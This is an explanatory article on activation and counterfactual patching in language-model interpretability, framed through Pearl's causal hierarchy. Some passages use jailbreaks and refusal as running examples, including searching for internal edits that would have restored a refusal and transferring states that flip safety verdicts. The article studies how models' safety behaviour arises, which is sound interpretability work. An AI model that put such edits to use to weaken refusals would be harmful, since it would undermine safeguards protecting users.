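# Counterfactual patching: showing what a language model would have output on one prompt had an internal activation been different

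## Activation patching and the three kinds of causal question

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a language model arrives at its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces some of the numbers it computes partway through (its activations), lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the new output with the old one. Researchers usually repeat this over many prompts and report an average. Counterfactual patching applies the technique to a single prompt, to show what the model would have output on that prompt had a particular activation been different. Someone investigating one harmful reply wants this kind of result, because an average over other prompts does not show what would have changed that reply.

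### From a prompt to a token

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which lets the computation at one token position draw on the vectors at other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. The residual stream at a position is the series of activations there, from the bottom layer to the top.

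In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so changing the eleventh token of a prompt leaves every activation at the first ten positions unchanged.

After the last layer, a step known as unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

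Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software that runs the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, either by taking the most probable token or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. One pass from prompt to probabilities is called a forward pass. To produce a longer reply, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

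TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, gives real numbers for GPT-2 Small, an early model with twelve layers. The prompt begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The token "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%. "John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%. Subtracting one logit from the other gives a logit difference of 2.74, and since softmax divides every token's term by the same sum, the sum cancels when one compares two tokens:

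$$\log \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

A logit difference of 2.74 means that "Mary" is about 15.5 times as probable as "John", because e^2.74 ≈ 15.5. Researchers favour the logit difference because it isolates the choice between the two names. The model must also determine whether a name comes next at all, rather than "the" or "them", but anything that raises or lowers both logits equally cancels in the subtraction.

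### One patch, step by step

The same tutorial contains a pair of prompts suited to patching. The correct completion of "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". If Mary gives the bag instead, the correct completion is "John". GPT-2 Small's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John" is 3.337 on the first prompt and −3.202 on the second.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know where in the model this difference arises. The Mary-gives prompt will be the target, whose run the experimenter alters, and the John-gives prompt will be the source prompt, which supplies the replacement value. *Attribution Patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the procedure for an almost identical pair of sentences:

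1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the target prompt without interfering, and note the logit difference of −3.202. This is the factual run.
3. Run the target prompt again and pick a site, say layer 6 at the position of the second "Mary". Up to that layer nothing changes. At the site, overwrite the vector with the one stored from the source prompt, and let the later layers compute from there.
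4. Read the logit difference of this patched run and compare it with −3.202.

The patched result typically lies between the two unpatched ones (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A score near −3.202 suggests that the swapped vector carried little of the difference between the prompts, or that later layers made little use of it. A score close to 3.337 means that this one vector was enough to make the model complete the target prompt as it completes the source prompt.

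Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and token position. For this pair of prompts, twelve layers and fifteen positions (including a start-of-text marker) give 180 patched runs, though the architecture determines many of the results in advance. The prompts share their first ten tokens, so the activations there are identical in both runs and swapping them does nothing. At the model's input, the prompts differ only at the position of the changed name. After the last layer, only the vector at the final position, over the word "to", feeds the prediction. Attention must therefore have moved the information from the name's position to the final one, and the patched runs show at which layers it did so.

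Patching a single vector is sometimes enough to change a model's answer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They took the layer-20 activation over the word "Tower" from a run on an Eiffel Tower prompt and inserted it at the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the prediction changed to "Paris".

The site can be smaller than a whole residual-stream vector. Heimersheim and Nanda mention the output of one multilayer perceptron, the output of one of the attention heads that work in parallel in each layer, and single neurons. The replacement value can also be zeros, an average or noise instead of an activation from another prompt.

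Other names for the method include causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020 as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used it to look for where GPT models store facts. According to *Week 5*, a page of Northeastern University course notes, they added noise to the input vectors for a prompt about the Space Needle's location, restored the original activations one site at a time, and checked how far each restoration brought back the answer "Seattle".

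### The forward pass as a structural causal model

To say precisely what a patch changes and what it leaves alone, one needs a statement of which quantities depend on which. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, define it as a set of variables, each with an equation of the form

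$$z_i = f_i(\epsilon_i, z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$$

together with a probability distribution over the terms $\epsilon_i$. The symbol $z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ stands for the direct causes of $z_i$, its "parents" within the model. The term $\epsilon_i$ is an exogenous variable, an input from outside that the equations do not explain. If $z_i$ is a student's exam grade, one parent might be hours of study, while the exogenous term gathers up everything else, from a good night's sleep to a lucky choice of questions.

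An intervention, written $do(z_i = c)$, replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the value that the whole system takes under the intervention when the exogenous variables, or outside inputs, keep the values they had in the actual case. For the student, that means the same sleep, the same questions and one more hour of study. Nobody has a record of a student's exogenous variables, so Pearl's procedure first infers them from what happened (abduction), then makes the change (action) and recomputes the outcome (prediction).

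A transformer's forward pass already has the form of such a model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \ldots, L, \qquad y = a^{(L)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a^{(l)}$ the activations at layer $l$, and $y$ the output. One can split each layer by position. Because attention runs in one direction, the activation at position $p$ then has as its parents the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to $p$. The prompt comes from outside, so it is exogenous. When the software draws the output token at random, the random draw is exogenous too. Everything in between follows from the trained weights. Patching a site with the value $a'$ is the intervention $do(a_p^{(l)} = a')$: the equation for that one activation goes, a constant replaces it, and all the others run as before.

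Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights know the equations that connect its variables, and they can change one variable while the rest of the system follows its usual rules. Epidemiologists and economists have to guess at their equations and can rarely make such a change. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs because they fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. But the equations relate only numbers, so labeling an activation with a concept such as "city" or "refusal" takes further evidence.

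### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactuals, often nicknamed seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates association with what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, and intervention with whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. For counterfactuals, Komanduri and colleagues use a student who wonders whether one more hour of study would have brought an A. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions are typically about the future result of an action, while counterfactual questions are about how something that has already happened could have gone differently. The three levels form a ladder because evidence from one level is generally not enough to answer a question on the next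 one up.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. For the associational question, a researcher collects many prompts, notes whether the model refused each one, and records a representation $h$ at some layer (the activation itself, or a version re-expressed in coordinates that may be easier to read). If $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, then $h$ helps predict whether the model will refuse. The researcher often trains a small classifier, called a probe, to make this prediction. A successful probe shows that refusal can be predicted from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information. An earlier layer might have detected some other property of the prompt, such as a mention of a weapon, that both affects $h$ and leads to refusal by a separate route.

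An experimenter can rule out that explanation by changing $h$ directly. They set the representation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, let the rest of the computation run, and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. If a model refuses 20 of 100 test prompts without the patch and 75 with it, the experimenter can conclude that, under the test conditions, intervening at this site changes how often the model refuses. This does not establish that the site is *the* refusal mechanism, since changes elsewhere might work equally well, and the effect may not extend to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

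A counterfactual question is about a particular forward pass that has already happened. Suppose a user typed a jailbreak, $x_0$, the model computed $h_0$, and the output $y_0$ was harmful compliance. To find what change to the activations would have made the model refuse, the investigator looks for a value $\tilde{h}$ such that $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ is a refusal, where $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ is the output $x_0$ would have given had $h$ been $\tilde{h}$. The same notation covers the simpler question of what a given change would have done. A correct answer to either question holds for that forward pass. Another jailbreak might need a different change, and extending the answer to it would take further assumptions about how the model's variables interact. So a counterfactual claim can apply more narrowly than an interventional one, even though it is higher on the ladder.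 This one covers a single forward pass, while the interventional result covers the hundred prompts of the test.

Researchers disagree about whether rerunning a model with a patch can establish a counterfactual claim. Joshi and colleagues count standard patching as interventional evidence only. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that, for a restricted class of questions about language models, the probabilities at all three levels have the same form and differ only in meaning.

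### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

Interpretability papers also use "counterfactual" in a looser sense, unrelated to the third level of the ladder. Mueller applies the word to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including zeros, averages and vectors from other prompts. Some researchers reserve the term for inputs whose correct answer differs from the original input's, but Mueller considers this too narrow because setting a neuron to another value by hand can alter the model's behaviour just as well. The course notes from Northeastern University come close to the narrow usage, where "counterfactual" patching means patching with activations from a different, meaningful prompt rather than with noise or zeros.

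All of these usages describe the replacement value without specifying how many prompts a result is about. A researcher could patch counterfactual activations into a thousand target prompts and publish the average change in logit difference. That finding would be interventional in Pearl's sense, even though every patched-in activation would be counterfactual in Mueller's.

Pearl uses "counterfactual" to describe the question. Joshi and colleagues follow this usage in an appendix that sorts interpretability methods by level. They place activation patching under intervention, with the sample finding that patching one attention head restores 80% of something. They list "counterfactual patching" separately at the third level, calling it a "per-instance counterfactual" and illustrating it with "For THIS prompt, had activation been x". The entry gives no separate procedure, and both methods may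 well overwrite a vector and let the run continue, but the claims differ. For the shopping sentences, the counterfactual claim would be that, on the prompt in which Mary gives the bag, GPT-2 Small would have output "Mary" instead of "John" if the layer-6 activation over the second "Mary" had been the one from the John-gives prompt.

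## Writing down a claim about one prompt

The claim about the shopping sentences is almost precise enough to test. It specifies the prompt, the layer, the position and the source of the new vector, but two of its phrases are ambiguous, so careful researchers could run different experiments and reach opposite answers. "Would have output 'Mary'" could mean that "Mary" becomes the most probable token, or only that it becomes more probable than "John". The "layer-6 activation" could mean the whole residual stream at that point, or only what layer 6 contributes to it.

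### What the researcher has to fix

The notation from the jailbreak example, $y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0)$, serves for any claim about one run. From here on, $h'$ is the replacement value, and $h_0$ and $y_0$ are the activation and output of the factual run. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use a longer form that displays more of the experiment:

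$$\mathcal{M}\big(x;\ h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\ell$ the layer, $t$ the token position and $x'$ the source prompt. In the paper's example, $x$ is "Paris is the capital of" and $x'$ is "Rome is the capital of".

Both expressions stand for an output, so neither is true or false until someone adds a comparison, such as "equals 'Mary'". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a clean input, a corrupted input, a site and a metric as the ingredients of a patching experiment. To make a claim about one run, a researcher must specify the factual run, the site, the replacement value, the outcome with its scoring rule, and whatever stays the same between the two runs.

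In the factual run, a chat model receives the user's words along with formatting and often hidden instructions, all of which affect its activations. The record therefore needs to include the full text that reached the model, the exact model version, and the output.

A claim can be trivial if it is vague about the site. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but would have output "Rome" had $a^{(5)}$ taken its value from "The Colosseum is in". In their notation, $a^{(5)}$ covers all of layer 5. If an experimenter replaces the activations at every position of that layer (which requires prompts with the same number of tokens), nothing from the Eiffel Tower run reaches the later layers, so the model must output whatever it would for the Colosseum prompt. The claim becomes informative once the site is smaller, such as layer 5 at the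 last token of "Tower".

A single layer and position can contain more than one activation to replace. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative instructions backfire, patches the same layer and position in two ways. Some runs replace the residual stream after the layer, which is the running total of everything the model has computed at that position. Others replace only the output of that layer's attention, which the model adds to the total. Li and colleagues used a larger site. To get enough cases in which the output changed, they divided the model's layers into four blocks, averaged the source activations over a block, and inserted the average at every layer in it. A claim that holds for a block may not hold for any of its layers alone.

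A researcher who claims what the model would have output "had this activation been different" has to specify the replacement value, either as numbers or as a recipe that yields them, such as "the activation at the same layer and position on this source prompt". The researcher also has to report the strength of the edit, because the result can depend on it. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, transfers states between safe and unsafe inputs at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The source state replaces the original completely only at strength 1, so a safety verdict might flip at 1 but hold at 0.25.

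As for the outcome, suppose a patch moves the logit difference on the Mary-gives prompt from −3.202 to −0.4. This raises "Mary" from about 4% as probable as "John" to about 67% as probable. A claim that the logit difference would have risen by more than 2 is therefore true, even though the model still would not have output "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend including at least one continuous measure, such as the logit difference, because a yes-or-no measure doesn't change until a threshold is crossed. A continuous measure is useful for tracing a component's contribution, but someone asking whether the model would have refused instead of giving a harmful reply also needs a yes-or-no measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to disparate results. A researcher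 who picks the measure after seeing the patched run can often find one that supports the claim.

A claim about whether the model refuses needs more detail than a claim about a single token. The researcher has to specify how many tokens the model generates, how the text will be classified (by a person, a list of stock phrases, or another language model), and what separates a refusal from a hedged answer.

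The prompt, the weights, and every activation that the site cannot influence stay the same. If the software draws tokens at random, the draws have to stay the same too. The model must recompute everything downstream of the patch. To save work, software often stores attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens. If the patched run reuses results from the factual run, part of the downstream computation keeps its old values. *Semantic Gravity Wells* avoids this with a fresh forward pass for each patch, and includes a check that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly. For longer replies, the experimenter must also decide whether the patch stays in place while the model generates the later tokens.

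### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With all of that settled, "this activation was responsible for that output" can still mean at least three things.

A specific claim is that this replacement value would have produced that output:

$$y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0) = y'$$

If one accepts a rerun as evidence, a single patched run refutes a claim about one prompt when its output differs from the one claimed. The Colosseum patch described earlier supports such a claim, since inserting the "Tower" activation gave "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues call such an activation causally sufficient to produce the source behaviour in the target context.

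An existence claim is that some replacement value would have produced the output:

$$\text{there is an } h' \in H \text{ such that } y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0) = y'$$

$H$ is the set of replacements that the researcher allows. The question about the jailbroken prompt asks whether $H$ contains a change that would have restored refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that searches for such changes. Finding one proves the existence claim, but refuting the claim requires either testing every member of $H$ or giving a proof that covers the whole set.

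*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) demonstrates such a proof for small image classifiers. The method keeps the input $x$ fixed, selects a circuit (a subset of the network's components), and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from another input $z$. A verification program tries to prove that, for every $z$ within a set distance of $x$, the logits stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the original network's. If it succeeds, the result holds for a continuous range of replacements, which no number of individual patched runs could establish.

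A necessity claim is that without this activation the output would not have occurred:

$$y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0) \neq y_0 \quad \text{for every } h' \in A$$

$A$ contains the values that count as the activation being absent. Joshi and colleagues use only zero. A researcher could also count the component's average over many prompts as absence, and the two choices may give different answers on the same prompt. Finding one value in $A$ under which the original output still appears refutes a necessity claim.

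Philosophers and computer scientists have also had trouble defining "cause". Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, distinguish a necessary cause, without which the effect would not have occurred, from an actual cause, the event that brought about the effect in the case at hand. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts a later definition by Halpern, which allows some other variables to be held at their actual values when testing whether changing the candidate cause would prevent the outcome. Holding other variables fixed matters when a network has a backup component. Removing the main component may leave the answer unchanged because the backup takes over, but removing it with the backup frozen at its factual value may change the answer. Anyone claiming that a component was necessary therefore has to specify what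 the rest of the network does.

If a specific claim is true and $h'$ belongs to $H$, the matching existence claim is also true, but necessity does not follow. The "Tower" activation adds information about Paris to the Colosseum run as well as replacing the original activation. If the experimenter had inserted zeros instead, the model might still have said "Rome", using information from other positions. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* also notes that establishing necessity would require additional interventions.

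If an activation is necessary for an output, removing it changes that output, but not necessarily to a particular alternative. For example, "Rome" might become "Italy" and never "Paris". Li and colleagues have their models predict both whether a patch changes the output and what the new output is.

### Why existence claims need limits

Without restrictions on the edit, an existence claim is almost always true. The reason is easiest to see at the model's last step, where each token's logit is

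$$z_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the unembedding, $w_t$ is a fixed vector of weights for token $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant, which many models omit. A dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, so an experimenter who wants the model to output token $t$ can set $h' = w_t$.

The trick can fail if another token's weight vector points in a similar direction and is longer. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) investigated how often no edit can succeed. They started from $w_t$, and whenever another token scored highest, they reflected the vector across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again. For tokens that still had not scored highest, they solved a set of linear inequalities, which either yields a suitable vector or proves that none exists.

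They found no unreachable tokens in any of the seven language models they tested. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary items. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) likewise treats it as a reasonable assumption that a large language model can predict every token. If there are no constants $b_t$, a token is unreachable when its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' weight vectors, because its logit is then always a weighted average of other logits and cannot exceed the highest of them.

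Some edit to the vector just before the output layer would have made the model answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, and the same is true of a request for a soup recipe. The next token depends on the prompt only through this vector, and the edit replaces all of it. Whether such an edit exists therefore depends on the unembedding weights, not on the prompt.

Moving the site to an earlier layer does not solve the problem. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for a design common in modern transformers, in which each part of a layer computes

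$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its length stays below a fixed limit however long $x$ is. For any continuous $f$, the term $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ therefore has a maximum length too, say $M$. To reach a target $y$, one needs an $x$ with

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side maps the ball of radius $M + \lVert y \rVert + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, which here is the required $x$. Every target can therefore be reached through one such step, and so through any stack of them. The argument also holds when only the final token position is edited, because changing that position does not affect the earlier ones. So for any layer and any chosen vector at the top, some vector at the final position of that layer produces the chosen one.

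Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result by getting GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which the model could not have seen in training. Their theorem does not give a quick way to find the required vectors, and it assumes direct control of the model's input vectors. A person typing a prompt can supply only the vectors of actual tokens, so the theorem does not imply that every output has a prompt that would produce it.

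Finding a suitable vector can still be feasible. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and optimised one vector, placed in front of a text, so that the model would predict that text. At an accuracy threshold of 99%, a single vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to recover passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or 792 tokens when the text consisted of random words. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that, in these experiments, vectors trained for the same text from different random starting points often ended up far apart. Because a successful search finds only one of many edits that would work, the researcher cannot present it as *the* change that was needed.

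An existence claim becomes informative when the set $H$ is small enough that it could have contained no successful edit. We can limit the size of the edit, for example by allowing only vectors whose distance from $h_0$ is at most a tenth of the length of $h_0$. If such an edit changes the answer, the factual run was close to a different output in at least one direction. We can instead limit the source of the edit by allowing only activations that the model computes at the same site on a fixed list of prompts. With 500 prompts, checking whether the claim is true takes at most 500 patched runs. The claim must name the layer and also state one of these limits.

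### Rewriting "this head caused the answer"

Suppose a researcher writes that attention head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small caused the answer "John" on the prompt in which Mary gives the bag. The sentence could mean any of the following, none of which is a reported result:

1. Specific: had the head's output at the final position been the vector it produces there on the John-gives prompt, the most probable next token would have been "Mary".
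2. Existence: among the vectors that the head produces at the final position on a fixed list of 500 prompts, at least one would have made "Mary" the most probable next token.
3. Necessity: had the head's output at the final position been its average over those 500 prompts, with all later components free to respond, "John" would not have been the most probable next token.

A single patched run would refute the specific claim if it gave any token other than "Mary", and the necessity claim if it still gave "John". The existence claim is false only if all 500 runs fail. None of the three claims implies that head 9.6 is the only component with such an effect. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a further claim, which requires the researcher to rule out the alternatives.

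### How often wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how closely published wording matches the evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. For each claim, an annotator recorded the highest level of Pearl's ladder that the method can support and the level that the wording suggests. The instructions put activation patching and wording such as "mediates" at the level of intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" at the counterfactual level. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, produced the main annotations under human oversight.

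Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method allows (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically because they described a patching result in counterfactual language. Claims in abstracts were overstated about as often as those in the rest of the papers (53.3% against 52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the pattern. In 12 of the 99 overstated claims, the only problem was a definite article or a conventional verb. Counting those 12 as acceptable lowers the rate to 47.0%.

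Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, which was below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 classified 41.9% as overstated when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight it had in the main annotation. Even good agreement would show only consistency, because the models trained on overlapping text, including papers from this field.

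The scoring also depends on what "encodes" means. The annotators' instructions classify it as a counterfactual word, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. By the checklist's standard, someone who trains a probe and concludes that a layer "encodes" sentiment has not overstated the result. The "roughly half" figure is therefore best read as a sign that the field has not settled its vocabulary.

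Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could take from the wording, and a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. One paper they used to calibrate the annotation had overstated wording by this standard, although several groups had independently replicated its findings.

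## Whether rerunning the model with a patch answers the question

The instructions for that pilot study classified all activation patching as intervention, so a patching paper's claim about what the model would have output on one prompt was automatically counted as overstated. This rule is fair only if rerunning a model with a patch cannot answer a counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues think it cannot, at least by itself, because Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps and, in their view, standard patching performs only one.

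### Why experiments alone do not settle counterfactuals

Pearl's procedure infers the exogenous variables from a record of what happened (abduction), makes the change (action) and recomputes the outcome with those variables held fixed (prediction). If several values fit the record, the answer is a probability:

$$P(Y_{X \leftarrow x'} = y \mid \text{record}) = \sum_u P(u \mid \text{record}) \; \mathbf{1}\big[Y_{X \leftarrow x'}(u) = y\big]$$

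Here $u$ runs over the possible settings of the exogenous variables, and $Y_{X \leftarrow x'}(u)$ is the outcome the altered equations give for that setting. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula for an experiment is the same except that $P(u)$ replaces $P(u \mid \text{record})$. An experimenter changes $X$ and gets newly drawn exogenous values. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that interventions only let one sample new observations, unrelated to the one that raised the question.

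For example, suppose $U$ is a hidden fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, $X$ is a switch that someone sets to 0 or 1, and $Y$ is a lamp that is off (0) or on (1). The lamp is wired so that either $Y = U$, and the switch has no effect, or $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, and the lamp is on when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1.

| Coin $U$ | $Y = U$, switch at 0 | $Y = U$, switch at 1 | $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, switch at 0 | $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, switch at 1 |
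|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | off | on |
| 1 | on | on | on | off |

Each column has one "off" and one "on". An engineer who flips the switch a million times will therefore find that the lamp is lit about half the time in either position, whichever equation is true, and that the switch has no effect on average.

Now suppose that on one occasion the switch was at 0 and the lamp was off. Would the lamp have been on if the switch had been at 1? Under both equations the coin must have landed on 0, so the top row of the table applies. The lamp would have stayed off if $Y = U$, but it would have been on if $Y = X \text{ xor } U$. The two models therefore agree on every experiment but imply opposite outcomes for this occasion. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two structural causal models can match on all interventions and still define different counterfactual outcomes.

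The engineer could settle the matter by trying the other switch position with the same coin flip, but each trial brings a new flip. Doctors have the same problem. If a patient takes an aspirin at noon and feels better by one o'clock, nobody can observe how that patient would have felt at one o'clock without it. No unit can be observed both treated and untreated at the same time, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Clinical trials compare groups instead, which gives average effects.

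### The objection that patching is only the action step

Joshi and colleagues apply the three steps to their Eiffel Tower prompt, which the model completes with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those from the Colosseum prompt.

For abduction, the researcher starts from the prompt, the output and all the recorded activations, and infers whatever latent or exogenous factors explain this particular run. Joshi and colleagues ask what about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led from this prompt to "Paris". For action, the researcher overwrites layer 5 with the Colosseum values. For prediction, the researcher continues the computation while holding the inferred factors fixed. If the result is "Rome", the researcher may say that this forward pass would have ended in "Rome".

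They argue that standard patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need. Most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability would then be interventional claims worded as counterfactuals. They make the same objection to interchange interventions, in which a researcher swaps part of the internal state between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In their view, this tests a regularity across pairs of inputs but gives no justified account of which exogenous quantities stay fixed in an individual case.

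The demand is reasonable in most sciences. Someone who observes the lamp without knowing the wiring cannot justify a claim about what would have happened on Tuesday. The question is whether a researcher who has a language model's weights and a saved prompt faces the same limitation.

### The case that nothing is left to infer

Consider one forward pass, and let the output be the logits or the most probable token, so that no random draw is involved. The prompt is then the only exogenous variable. The weights are constants in the equations. For any prompt $x$ and replacement value $h'$, the altered equations give a single output:

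$$y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x) = g(h', x)$$

where $g$ stands for running the network on $x$ with the site overwritten. Abduction asks which values of $x$ fit the record. The record contains the prompt $x_0$, so $P(x_0 \mid \text{record}) = 1$ and every other prompt has probability zero. The sum in Pearl's formula shrinks to one term, and the counterfactual output is $g(h', x_0)$. A patched run on $x_0$ computes exactly that.

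So the rerun performs all three steps, though two of them take no extra work. Reusing the saved prompt completes abduction, overwriting the site is the action, and the network's later layers, which are the structural equations, compute the prediction. It doesn't matter if the researcher recorded only one activation from the factual run, because the rerun recomputes all the others from the prompt, and those that the patch cannot affect keep their original values.

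In the Eiffel Tower case, the prompt and the weights alone determined the step to "Paris", which answers Joshi and colleagues' question about the internal state. Their definition of a counterfactual output also suggests this answer. They define it as the output that an intervention would have produced "while holding all other external factors fixed", and the only external factor here is the prompt, which stays the same in the rerun.

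A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the patch. This avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that only one of the two outcomes can normally be observed for the same subject. The order of the runs makes no difference because a forward pass doesn't change the weights, whereas a patient who takes an aspirin on Monday is slightly different on Tuesday.

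Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple high-level model is a faithful account of a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in one sense already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, because its weights, activation functions and vectors account for everything it does. The paper adds that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. Its theory leaves out probability because neural networks are deterministic. The inputs in its models correspond to what other authors call exogenous variables.

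They also point out that the argument requires equations without loops. With loops, the inputs may not determine the outcome. In one of their examples, $X$ is 6 if $Y$ is true and 0 otherwise, while $Y$ is true if $X$ exceeds 5. Both "$X = 6$, $Y$ true" and "$X = 0$, $Y$ false" satisfy these equations. A model without loops always has exactly one solution for given inputs. A transformer's forward pass has no loops because each layer takes input only from the layers below it, and a patch that sets a site to a constant cannot create one.

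*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) comes closest to stating the conclusion. Its running example is a small network whose only exogenous variable is the input, with "no extra randomness inside the network". When the input and intervention are fixed, the resulting state is a list of values rather than a distribution, and it becomes random only when someone samples the inputs or interventions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph, in which the exogenous variables determine every other value. It also cautions that this causal model describes the network and implies nothing about whether the network has learned a causal model of the world or can reason about causes.

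We can test the argument by building the coin into a network. Suppose two networks each take a prompt of two bits, $v$ and $u$, and copy $v$ into a hidden activation $h$. One outputs $y = u$ and the other outputs $y = h \text{ xor } u$. Suppose also that $u$ is 1 on half the test prompts. Whether a researcher patches $h$ to 0 or to 1 on every prompt, both networks output 1 half the time. Average effects over the test set therefore cannot distinguish the networks, just as the engineer could not identify the lamp's wiring from the experiments.

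But rerunning a single prompt with $h$ patched to 1 can distinguish the two networks. Both output 0 on the prompt $v = 0$, $u = 0$, but with the patch, one still outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. The rerun answers the question that experiments on the lamp left open because the "coin" is part of the prompt here, so the researcher can reuse it.

This also shows that Joshi and colleagues are right about papers that report only the average over test prompts, because the average leaves out the information needed to support a claim about any one prompt. The individual patched runs contain that information, so the evidence for a counterfactual claim about a prompt is the patched run on that prompt.

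### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes that someone saved the prompt. If only a screenshot of a harmful reply survives, many prompts could have produced it, and abduction requires inferring which one was likely used. An outside investigator faces the same problem when a company adds hidden instructions to the user's message, because the investigator does not know the full value of the exogenous variable.

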